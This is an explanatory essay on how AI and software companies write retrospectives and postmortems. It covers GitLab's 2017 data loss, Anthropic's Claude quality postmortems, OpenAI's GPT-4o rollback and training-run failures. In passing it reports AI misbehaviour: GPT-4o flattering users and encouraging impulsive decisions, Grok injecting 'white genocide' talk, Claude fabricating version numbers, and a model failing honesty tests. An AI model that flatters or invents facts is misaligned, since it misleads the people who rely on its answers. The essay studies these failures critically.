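# How AI companies report on costly and failed technical projects

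## What a project retrospective is and what it should contain

A project retrospective is a team's account of what it attempted, what happened and what it learned, written after the project ends or reaches a milestone. AI companies report on their projects unevenly. They usually release a launch post and benchmark scores for a successful model, and often a technical paper, but their only comment on a project that failed or ran over budget may be one sentence from a spokesperson, if they comment at all.

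Meta, the owner of Facebook, has had both outcomes within one family of models. On April 5, 2025, it released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), ranked Scout as the best multimodal model in its class (a multimodal model handles images as well as text). Ahmed Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Al-Dahle called it "our most powerful model yet" and placed it ahead of rivals on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta never released it to the public. In May, Nusca's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, the New York Times reported, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation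 on openness*, that Meta had finished training Behemoth, held it back over weak internal results and then stopped testing it. A spokesperson replied in general terms that Meta had not released everything it had developed. Meta does not appear to have published any account of why the project ended or what it cost.

A retrospective on a single fault or incident is called a postmortem, and usually has a timeline, a list of causes and some promised changes. Both retrospectives and postmortems consist mostly of developer claims, which are statements about a system or project by the company that built it or profits from it. A developer claim can be true, but a reader can seldom tell from the claim alone. This is why independent evaluation matters, meaning a test by people who did not build the system, do not gain from the result and are free to publish what they find.

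### The blameless postmortem

The practice comes from software operations, the work of keeping online services running. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering*, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps people took to resolve it, its root causes and the follow-up work meant to stop it from happening again.

Google's teams decide in advance which events call for a postmortem. Typical triggers are an outage beyond a certain threshold, any loss of data, an engineer having to intervene manually, or a monitoring system missing the problem. Google says this lets everyone know when a postmortem is due. Setting the triggers in advance also makes it harder for a team to decide afterwards that an embarrassing incident was too small to write up.

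"Blameless" means that the writers assume everyone involved had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had. Google traces the idea to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy argued for it on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2013). He was arguing against an older habit of looking for the person to fire, retrain or keep away from dangerous equipment, which the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls the "Bad Apple Theory". According to *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, an Etsy engineer who broke something described, without fear of punishment, what they had done, what effects they saw, and what they had expected and assumed. The expectations and assumptions are the most valuable part, because often only the person who typed the wrong command knows why it looked right at the time, and they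 have good reason to keep quiet if the answer will get them fired.

All this protects employees from their employer but does not protect a company from its customers. Google's procedure is mainly internal, and publishing a postmortem outside the company is optional. Senior engineers review a draft for completeness, then the team circulates it to other engineers and files it in a repository. Another chapter titled *Postmortem Culture*, in Google's companion workbook, recommends sharing postmortems as widely as possible, "perhaps even with your customers".

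The most useful part of the workbook chapter is its worked example. Google's engineers were retiring one rack of machines and reran the automated process after part of it failed. By then the list of machines to wipe was empty, and a bug made the software treat the empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type in the world. Few users noticed, because their traffic went to Google's main data centers instead, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

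Google publishes two write-ups of this event, a deliberately poor one and the real one. The only number in the poor version is the duration. Its section on recovery is blank, four people share ownership of the document, and one proposed fix is to "make humans less error-prone". The team finished it four months late and did not share it with anyone else. The real postmortem circulated in less than a week and links traffic levels and other measurements to the underlying data. Every promised fix in it has an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end state, such as an alert that fires when more than a set share of machines disappears.

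Google reports that it has fewer outages overall because of its postmortems, and that a similar fault three years later did far less damage because of the earlier fixes. Both statements are plausible, but they are Google's own claims, and neither chapter contains the outage counts needed to check them.

### GitLab's account of its 2017 data loss

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, published the kind of postmortem that Google mostly keeps in-house. On January 31, 2017, a GitLab engineer deleted most of the live database behind GitLab.com. The company published its full account, *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), ten days later.

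GitLab's timeline starts about six hours before the deletion, when an engineer copied the live database by hand to try out an unrelated improvement. That evening, heavy load broke the process that kept a standby database in step with the main one. To restart that process, an engineer had to empty the standby's data directory. At about 23:30 UTC the engineer ran the deletion on the main database by mistake and stopped it a second or two later. In its first notice, GitLab reported that about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained.

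Then GitLab's backups failed. The daily backup program was four major versions behind the database software and had been failing with an error. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving server rejected them because they lacked the proper authentication, so nobody knew about the failures. GitLab had turned on disk snapshots for its file servers but not its databases, because it assumed the other backups were enough. The only usable copy was the one from six hours earlier, which existed by luck. It was stored on cheap, slow disks, and moving it back took around 18 hours. GitLab estimated that it permanently lost 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

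To find causes, GitLab used a method called "the 5 Whys", which means asking why the failure happened, then why that answer was so, and so on. One chain of answers runs from the deleted directory back through the broken standby and the heavy load to a background job that was trying to remove a GitLab employee's account, because a troll had reported the employee for abuse. The other, more useful chain ends with the finding that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. If GitLab had stopped at "an engineer deleted the wrong directory", its explanation would have been accurate, but the problem with the backups would have remained.

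GitLab listed 15 improvements and gave 13 of them numbers in its issue tracker, including one entry that tracked the status of the rest. During the recovery, it kept its working notes in a public document and streamed the work on YouTube, with about 5,000 viewers at the peak. Increment's *The benefits of transparency* reports that GitLab changed its instructions for on-call engineers so that it would livestream every severe outage. The engineer who deleted the data had put their own name in the notes and did not mind it being public, but GitLab decided to remove names from then on because others might mind.

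Outsiders responded to GitLab's disclosure within a day. In EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017), posted the day after the deletion, a database specialist thanked GitLab for publishing and pointed to a recently fixed bug that could make the standby process hang, but said it was not certain that GitLab had hit it. Readers can also spot small errors in a detailed account. GitLab's summary gives midnight as the end of the window of lost data, while a later passage gives 23:30.

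GitLab gave no figure for the money or staff time it lost to the outage. This is a minor gap in a report on an outage, because everyone knows the service is meant to run and keep its data, and the main harm falls on users. When a project is meant to build something new, outsiders may not know its aim, and its budget may be the most important fact about it. The postmortem format therefore needs some additions before it will work for AI projects generally.

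### Four kinds of project

Faults in a deployed service most resemble GitLab's case. Users notice them, so the company is under some pressure to explain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published postmortems on such faults. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began steering unrelated conversations toward "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions and promised to publish the instructions for review, as Nusca reported.

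A training run is the long computation that fits a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to data. Runs can be enormous. *Llama 4*, a page of technical notes by Lockwood, lists two trillion parameters for the Behemoth model, and 32,000 processors and more than 30 trillion tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes, for its training. Runs are also private, so if one goes badly and the company says nothing, outsiders may never learn that it happened.

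Companies also cancel models before release and withdraw products after it. In September 2026 OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which credits the news to the Wall Street Journal, traces the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI launched the video app Sora on September 30, 2025, with the announcement *Sora 2 is here* (2025), and closed it on April 26, 2026. A spokesperson told CBS News, in *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, that demand for computing was growing and that the team would concentrate on simulating the physical world for robotics. OpenAI's help page, *What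 to know about the Sora discontinuation*, covered exports, refunds, unused credits and the deletion of customers' data. A closure notice like this one tells users what to do next. It doesn't have to explain what the developers learned, which a retrospective should do.

The newest kind of project is software written by agents, such as the 2026 rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or command line. The software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory is called a harness. Developers usually judge the program an agent writes by a test suite, a collection of automatic checks that it must pass. If the company releases the code, outsiders can read it and run it, an advantage they don't have with a failed training run.

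### Six questions for any account

The same six questions apply to all four kinds. An answer can be an estimate or a statement that the company is withholding the figure. Companies have good reasons to withhold some things. Google, for example, keeps anything that might identify a user out of even its internal postmortems.

1. What was the aim, and did the company fix it in advance? Without a target on record, almost any result can pass for the intended one. The reverse happens too. Nusca pointed out that Meta had never publicly committed to a release date for Behemoth, so the press was measuring a delay against dates that Meta had not announced.

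2. What did the team try, including what it discarded? Selective reporting means publishing the favorable results and leaving out the others. Suppose a team sets an agent the same task ten times and describes the one attempt that worked. Every sentence may be accurate, yet the reader will expect the method to work the first time, when its record is one in ten.

3. What did it cost in money, computing and staff time? Any published figure has a cost boundary, the line between the spending it counts and the spending it leaves out. Companies often state the cost of agents' work at API pricing, the list price that customers pay per token. Take an invented case in which a company reports that agents wrote a program for $50,000 at API pricing. If three failed attempts of the same size came first, the bill for the model was $200,000. If two engineers spent half a year building the harness and checking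 the output, their pay could come to as much again. And if the company owns the model, list price is not what it paid. The $50,000 is a correct answer to a narrow question, so the account has to state the question.

4. How did the outcome compare with the aim? The comparison needs numbers, in the same units as the target. Google's advice is that a well-informed estimate beats no figure at all. For software, passing the test suite settles only what the tests cover. A regression, something that worked before a change and fails after it, can slip through wherever nobody wrote a test.

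5. What caused the failures? "The model failed its safety tests" and "performance was disappointing" describe outcomes. A cause would be whatever in the data, the training method or the management of the project produced them. GitLab needed eight successive questions to get from a slow recovery to a backup procedure without an owner, and only the last answer told it whom to appoint.

6. What can an outsider check? This depends largely on artifacts, the things a project produced, such as code, logs or model weights (the parameters of a trained model). *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical survey of the family, lists Scout and Maverick as open-weight releases, which means that anyone with enough hardware can download them and test Meta's claims. Behemoth appears there only as a preview. Nobody outside Meta can rerun the benchmarks on which it beat its rivals, or find out what went wrong with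 it. Smaller artifacts help as well: GitLab's numbered list of fixes let any reader look up, months later, whether the company had done what it promised.

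## Postmortems on faults in deployed models

When GitLab lost its database, users could see that something was wrong. A fault in a language model can be harder to notice, because the model keeps answering at the usual speed while its answers get worse. The same request can also produce a different answer each time, so a customer who gets a bad answer can't easily tell whether the cause was a fault, chance or a badly worded prompt, and depends on the company to say whether anything changed.

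Companies usually report faults first on a status page, a public log of current and past incidents. OpenAI's *We’re seeing elevated latency, timeouts, and interrupted streaming* (2026) covers a problem with two of its smaller models on July 27. In the second of two updates, posted two hours after the first, OpenAI announced that everything had recovered but gave no cause. It also gave no cause for a fault in its advertising service on October 26. Announcing the recovery may be enough for an outage, which is over once the service is back. After a fault in quality, customers also need to know which of the answers they have already used might be wrong. In the first notice of *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), opened on October 27, OpenAI named three affected API services and promised an update when it knew more, which is about as much as any company can offer in the first few minutes.

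The September 9 entry in *Model output quality* (2025), on Anthropic's status page, describes two bugs in Claude and lists the models they affected and the dates they were live. On September 12 Anthropic promised a technical postmortem, which it published on September 17.

### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* opens with complaints from users in early August 2025. Anthropic found them hard to tell apart from ordinary feedback, and began investigating only late in the month, when they became more frequent. It found that three separate faults had overlapped.

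The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model with a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. From August 5, about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake and came back with worse answers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines sent many more requests to them, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share was much smaller on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests.

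The second fault was easier to see. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to speed up text generation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer. A reply to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, or code might contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

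The third fault was in the selection of tokens. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random from among the most likely. The model is too big for one chip, so finding the most likely tokens requires comparing results from many chips. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model was computing probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, was converting some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the calculation could therefore rank different tokens first, and the most probable one could be lost. Anthropic added a workaround.

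In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used approximate top-k, a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens without ranking them exactly. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The company then tried the exact method, found it was no longer much slower, and switched to it.

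Anthropic's postmortem distinguishes what the company had confirmed about the bug from what it suspected. Anthropic had confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and had reports from Opus 3 users that were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. The postmortem also includes short pieces of code that reproduce the errors. Few companies publish this much about their infrastructure, and Anthropic wrote that it doesn't usually do so either.

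The postmortem also corrects the impression left by Anthropic's status page, which said on September 9 that the routing fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and that a fix had been rolled out. According to the postmortem, Anthropic first deployed the fix on September 4, finished rolling it out to its own platforms by September 16, and was still working on Bedrock when it published the postmortem.

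### How 0.8% of requests can reach 30% of users

The figures of 0.8% and 30% look hard to reconcile, but they count different things. Suppose that every request has the same chance p of going to the wrong server, whatever happened to the requests before it. A user who sends n requests escapes only if all of them go to the right place, which has a probability of (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one bad request is therefore

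1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.008 and n = 45, this is 1 − 0.992^45, or about 30%. Forty-five requests is not many for a coding agent, which sends a new one each time it has read a file or run a command. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, two requests are enough to give a 29% chance. (Anthropic has not published how many requests its users sent, so the 45 only illustrates the effect.)

The calculation assumes that requests are independent, but Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. If 1,000 users send 45 requests each and 0.8% of the requests go to a wrong server, 360 requests are misrouted. When requests are independent, about 300 users are affected, most of them only once. If routing is perfectly sticky, so that each user stays on one server throughout, eight users have all their requests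 misrouted and the other 992 are unaffected.

Stickiness means that a given error rate reaches fewer users but affects each of them more, so much of the 30% probably came from the days after August 29, when the rate was far above 0.8%. It also helps explain why the complaints were so confusing, since one developer could have problems all afternoon while a colleague had none. Anthropic acknowledged that some users were affected more than others but did not publish how many or how much more, which would have been the most useful numbers for an affected customer.

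Anthropic gave several reasons for taking so long to find the faults. Its evaluations did not pick up what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them to that day's change in traffic. Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, continuous evaluations on the live service, and better tools for tracing complaints without reading private conversations. Unlike GitLab's list of fixes, these promises had no public tracking numbers, and Anthropic set no dates for them.

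### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic published another postmortem seven months later, on April 23, 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* also traces a month of complaints to three separate causes. This time the faults were in Claude Code and two related products, and they did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API.

The first cause was a deliberate change to Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons in text before it answers. Some users had complained that at high effort Claude Code thought for so long that it seemed frozen, so on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find,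 but most people stayed on the default. On April 7, Anthropic reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

The second cause was a bug in a feature meant to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. It also caches the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper, but the cache expires after a period of inactivity. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of the bug, Claude Code deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also stopped requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers hit their usage limits sooner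 than they expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

The third change came on April 16, with the release of Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to be wordy. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to see the effect of each. On one evaluation, the new line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the line on April 20. It did not name the evaluation, and it's not clear whether 3% means percentage points or how much the score normally varies between runs.

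| Fault | Live | Days | Extent that Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, 2025 (start of the fix) | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour; about 30% of Claude Code users |
| Out-of-place characters | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | 8 | "A small subset of users" |
| Compiler bug in token selection | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) to September 4, 2025 on Haiku 3.5, and to September 12 on Opus 3 | 9 to 18 | None |
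| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | 34 | None |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | 15 | None |
| Word limit | April 16 to April 20, 2026 | 4 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The April postmortem is clearer than the September one about decisions but less informative about scale. It does not give the number of users or sessions that any of the three changes affected. Neither postmortem gives a figure for what the faults cost Anthropic or its customers, although the company reset every subscriber's usage limits in April.

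### What happened to the September promises

The kinds of check that Anthropic had promised to improve missed the faults it reported in April 2026. In September 2025 it wrote that the first complaints about earlier faults were "difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". In April it wrote almost the same sentence about the complaints of early March, and added that neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations had reproduced the problems at first.

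Anthropic may have kept its promises, and they may have covered the wrong thing. They were mostly about the servers that run the models, and those servers were working in April. All spring, the live models would have passed an evaluation that sent them questions directly. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle for over an hour, so an automatic test that runs without a break would not have triggered it. The word limit is harder to excuse, because an evaluation that could detect the damage either existed or could be built within days, and Anthropic did not run one before release.

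The April postmortem does not mention the September one, so readers outside Anthropic can't tell whether the company built the promised evaluations and they failed, or had not finished building them. Anthropic could have made this clear with one sentence on each earlier promise.

The new promises are more specific. The deletion bug had passed human and automatic code review and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, had made it hard to reproduce. So Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact version customers get. It also tested its automatic reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not, and Anthropic is now giving the reviewer more of that context. The company also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's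 system prompt, and to gradually roll out any change that might reduce intelligence. These rules are sensible, but customers can't check whether Anthropic follows them. One user quoted by InfoQ (2026) asked Anthropic simply to tell people when it changes the system prompt, since it had published benchmark scores using an older one.

### A customer measures the decline

On April 2, three weeks before Anthropic published its April postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint in Claude Code's public issue tracker, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The complaint was based on an analysis of 6,852 session files, the logs that Claude Code keeps on a user's computer. Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted a copy of the analysis under the name benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering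 Workflows*, and noted that Claude had produced it from his data.

The logs cover four programming projects from January 30 to April 1. Claude read 6.6 files per edit until February 12, but only 2.0 from March 8 to March 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the developers interrupted it more than six times as often.

Laurenzo's analysis also contains an estimate of how much Claude was reasoning. This took some ingenuity, because in early March Claude Code had begun to leave the text of the reasoning out of its logs. Each block of reasoning still came with a signature, a string of characters that grew longer as the reasoning did. In 7,146 blocks where both were available, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. Judging by the signatures, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters at the start of February to 720 by the end of the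 month, before the text disappeared from view. The analysis concludes that Anthropic had cut back the reasoning and that hiding it kept users from noticing. (The estimate assumes that Anthropic did not change the format of the signatures in the meantime.)

These logs are good evidence that Claude's behavior changed on these projects, but much weaker evidence of why. A drop in the number of files read could come from less reasoning, a different model, different instructions from the harness or different work, and several of these changes happened at once. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in February, just as the "good" period was ending, so the comparison may partly be between two models. Vanik had also gone from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. In a Hacker News thread titled *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks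 with Feb updates*, one commenter suggested that dozens of agents adding more than 100,000 lines in a weekend might have produced code that no model could maintain. Several others, who gave Claude small, closely reviewed tasks, had seen no decline.

Some of the analysis's more dramatic numbers are unreliable. It estimates that usage would have cost $345 at list prices in February and $42,121 in March. But it counts 5,608 prompts in February and only 1,498 requests to the model. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so most of February's requests are probably missing from the logs. The analysis also reports that a script for catching Claude when it tried to stop work too early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. The developers had written the script in response to the problem, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script did not exist yet.

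On April 6, Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team disputed the main inference of Laurenzo's analysis. Hiding the reasoning from users, he wrote, did not affect how much the model reasoned. He pointed to two other changes that could have reduced it. On February 9, with Opus 4.6, Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason. In early March, it had lowered the default effort to a level he described as a "sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic reversed the second change on April 7.

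The April postmortem confirmed Laurenzo's main complaint that Claude Code had got worse, partly because it was reasoning less. But the postmortem's dates don't fit her data very well. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the next week, before any of the three changes Anthropic listed. The deletion bug overlaps with only the last week of her logs, and the word limit came after they end.

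Adaptive thinking is the obvious candidate for the cause of the February problems, and Anthropic had some evidence that it was at fault. In a later reply, Cherny said he had read five transcripts from another user, all recorded at high effort. In the turns where Claude had made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, it had not reasoned at all. He wrote that the data pointed to adaptive thinking giving some turns too little reasoning, that Anthropic was investigating, and that users could switch it off in the meantime. Some who did so reported a large improvement, though the user who had supplied the transcripts soon posted more failures. The postmortem's most serious omission is that it does not mention adaptive thinking.

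Laurenzo's suspicion that Anthropic was limiting reasoning when its servers were busy is also unresolved. The logs provide little support for it. After March 8 the estimated reasoning was, if anything, shorter in the evenings and at night than in working hours, and the figure for one of the best hours is based on only 13 blocks. In September 2025 Anthropic had flatly denied lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load. In April it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". That is accurate only if "models" excludes the settings that Claude Code sends to them, since Anthropic had knowingly accepted slightly lower intelligence when it changed the default effort. Laurenzo had asked for a count of the reasoning tokens in each response so that customers could check for themselves. The postmortem addresses neither that request nor a complaint InfoQ found on Reddit that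 Claude Code was giving some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model.

Anthropic also did some damage by being slow to acknowledge that anything was wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response and that several had canceled their subscriptions.

### OpenAI's two accounts of a flattering model

In both of Anthropic's cases, users correctly reported problems that the evaluations did not show. OpenAI had a similar case a year earlier, but some of its staff had noticed the problem before the launch.

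On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that Tuesday. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and listed some general remedies, such as better training techniques and more ways for users to test models before release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* did not describe how OpenAI had tested the update or say whether anyone had objected. Willison (2025) called the explanation "relatively thin".

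OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and is a real postmortem. It first explains that, when OpenAI trains such updates, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal could favor flattery, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together had weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

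OpenAI then wrote that before the launch, its standard evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users had looked good. None of its launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand had reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions, which it wrote was "the wrong call."

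The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such a test. The testers were the only check that did not depend on whether users were pleased, and OpenAI had no rule requiring it to give their doubts any weight.

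OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems of behavior, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the faulty update in advance because it expected few people to notice it.

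Willison compared the second account to a good outage postmortem, and its explanation of causes and decisions merits the comparison, but it gives almost no numbers. OpenAI did not publish how many people took part in the A/B test, how strongly they preferred the new model, how many testers had doubts or how much more sycophantic the update was than the previous version. The first account mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but neither includes an estimate of how many received harmful answers. The first, shorter account was accurate in saying that OpenAI had relied too much on short-term feedback, but only the second disclosed that testers had raised doubts and that the company had launched the update anyway.

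## Training runs and cancelled models

Outsiders usually can't observe a training run, so the public has to rely on the developer's account of what happened. By contrast, GPT-4o's users could see that it was flattering them, and Laurenzo could count how many files Claude read before each edit. A few developers have published detailed records of their training runs, including what broke and what they did about it.

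A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. At each step, the software processes a batch of text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. In a healthy run, the loss drops steeply at first and then slowly for weeks. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model that engineers can restart from if something fails.

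### What goes wrong

When a training run is interrupted, the cause is usually a hardware fault. The GPUs, the chips that do the calculations, normally work in lockstep, so one faulty chip can halt thousands. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper from Meta, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Midday heat also slowed the chips, cutting training speed by 1–2%.

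Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so it lost an average of less than 17 minutes per interruption. If it had saved a checkpoint only once an hour, each unexpected failure would have destroyed half an hour of work on average, and those failures alone would have used up 16% of the 54 days.

Loss spikes, sudden jumps in a model's prediction error during training, are harder to explain. Many fade within a few steps, but some ruin the model unless engineers step in. The cause can be the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step), the data or the model's design. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two spikes at the very start of a run, which the developers traced to stretches of text with abnormally little variety, such as a single repeated token.

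*Plumbline* (2026) catalogs 61 problems in training software, some of them silent, meaning that they raise no error and the loss keeps falling. In one group of problems, a run that resumed from a checkpoint continued normally, but its loss differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%. *Plumbline*'s convergence tests were the first to find 21 of the problems, and only one of those was silent. Watching the loss is useful mainly for catching faults that stop or destabilize a run.

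Chips can also return wrong numbers without reporting a fault. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a run on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, after investigations that took several hours to several days.

### Meta's logbook

In 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model built to be comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, along with the logbook its engineers kept during training in 2021–22. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) noted that complete logbooks had appeared only "on rare occasions" and gave Meta's as its example.

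Meta's paper *OPT* (2022) reports that hardware failures forced engineers to restart a training run by hand at least 35 times over two months on 992 GPUs. They also took more than 100 machines out of service because of the failures, and Meta estimated that the run restarted automatically another 70 or more times. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey that drew on Meta's records, found over 40 interruptions in one two-week period.

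The loss also diverged several times, meaning that it rose and did not come back down. The engineers noticed that this tended to happen when a scaling factor, used to keep very small numbers from being rounded to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, collapsed toward zero. They recovered by lowering the learning rate and restarting from a checkpoint where the factor was still healthy. They also recorded trying a simpler optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes), but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor, they reported, fixed only some of the divergences.

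Counts like these let outsiders compare runs. The table below uses an assumed figure of eight GPUs per server and includes only interruptions that the developers attributed to hardware.

| Run | GPUs | Hardware interruptions per day | Per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 1.8 | 14 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| The 32,000-GPU run | About 32,000 | 7.2 | 1.8 |

The developers didn't all count the same way, so the gap between the last two rates may mean little, but the fall from 14 is too large to dismiss. Servers became much more reliable, or engineers became much better at keeping them running, but clusters grew so fast that the number of interruptions per day still rose.

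### Marin's loss spikes

The most complete recent account of a run in trouble comes from Marin, an open project led from Stanford University. In its retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model, the team describes starting with a recipe that had worked at 8 billion parameters, but the larger model's loss spiked far more often. Marin works in public, so outsiders also saw the spikes and sent conflicting advice, with some saying the run was doomed. The team carried on because the loss recovered quickly each time and, according to Marin's working notes, because the model was performing much better than the team's other test models for the amount of computing it had used.

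The team tried several ways of limiting the damage. At about 56,400 steps it tightened the cap on the gradient, the calculated correction to the parameters. At about 72,200 it also capped the size of the change made to the parameters, then accidentally turned that cap off for several thousand steps. It also set the software to skip suspicious steps. By 80,000 steps the spikes were unavoidable. The team rebuilt the optimizer's internal records from the last good checkpoint, which helped for a few thousand steps. It tried a different optimizer, Muon, but abandoned it when the loss started climbing.

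Marin concluded that the fault lay in the model's attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It added QK-Norm, which rescales the quantities that attention compares so that they can't grow out of control, and resumed training from the weights saved at step 80,000. The loss was worse at first, recovered after about 10 billion tokens and never spiked that way again. The main evidence for the diagnosis is that the fix worked. Marin acknowledges that Meta seems to have trained larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so better tuning might also have worked.

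Marin blames "hubris" for its decision not to use QK-Norm from the start. The 8B model and a trial run at 70B had both been stable without it. Etsy wanted its engineers to make this kind of admission.

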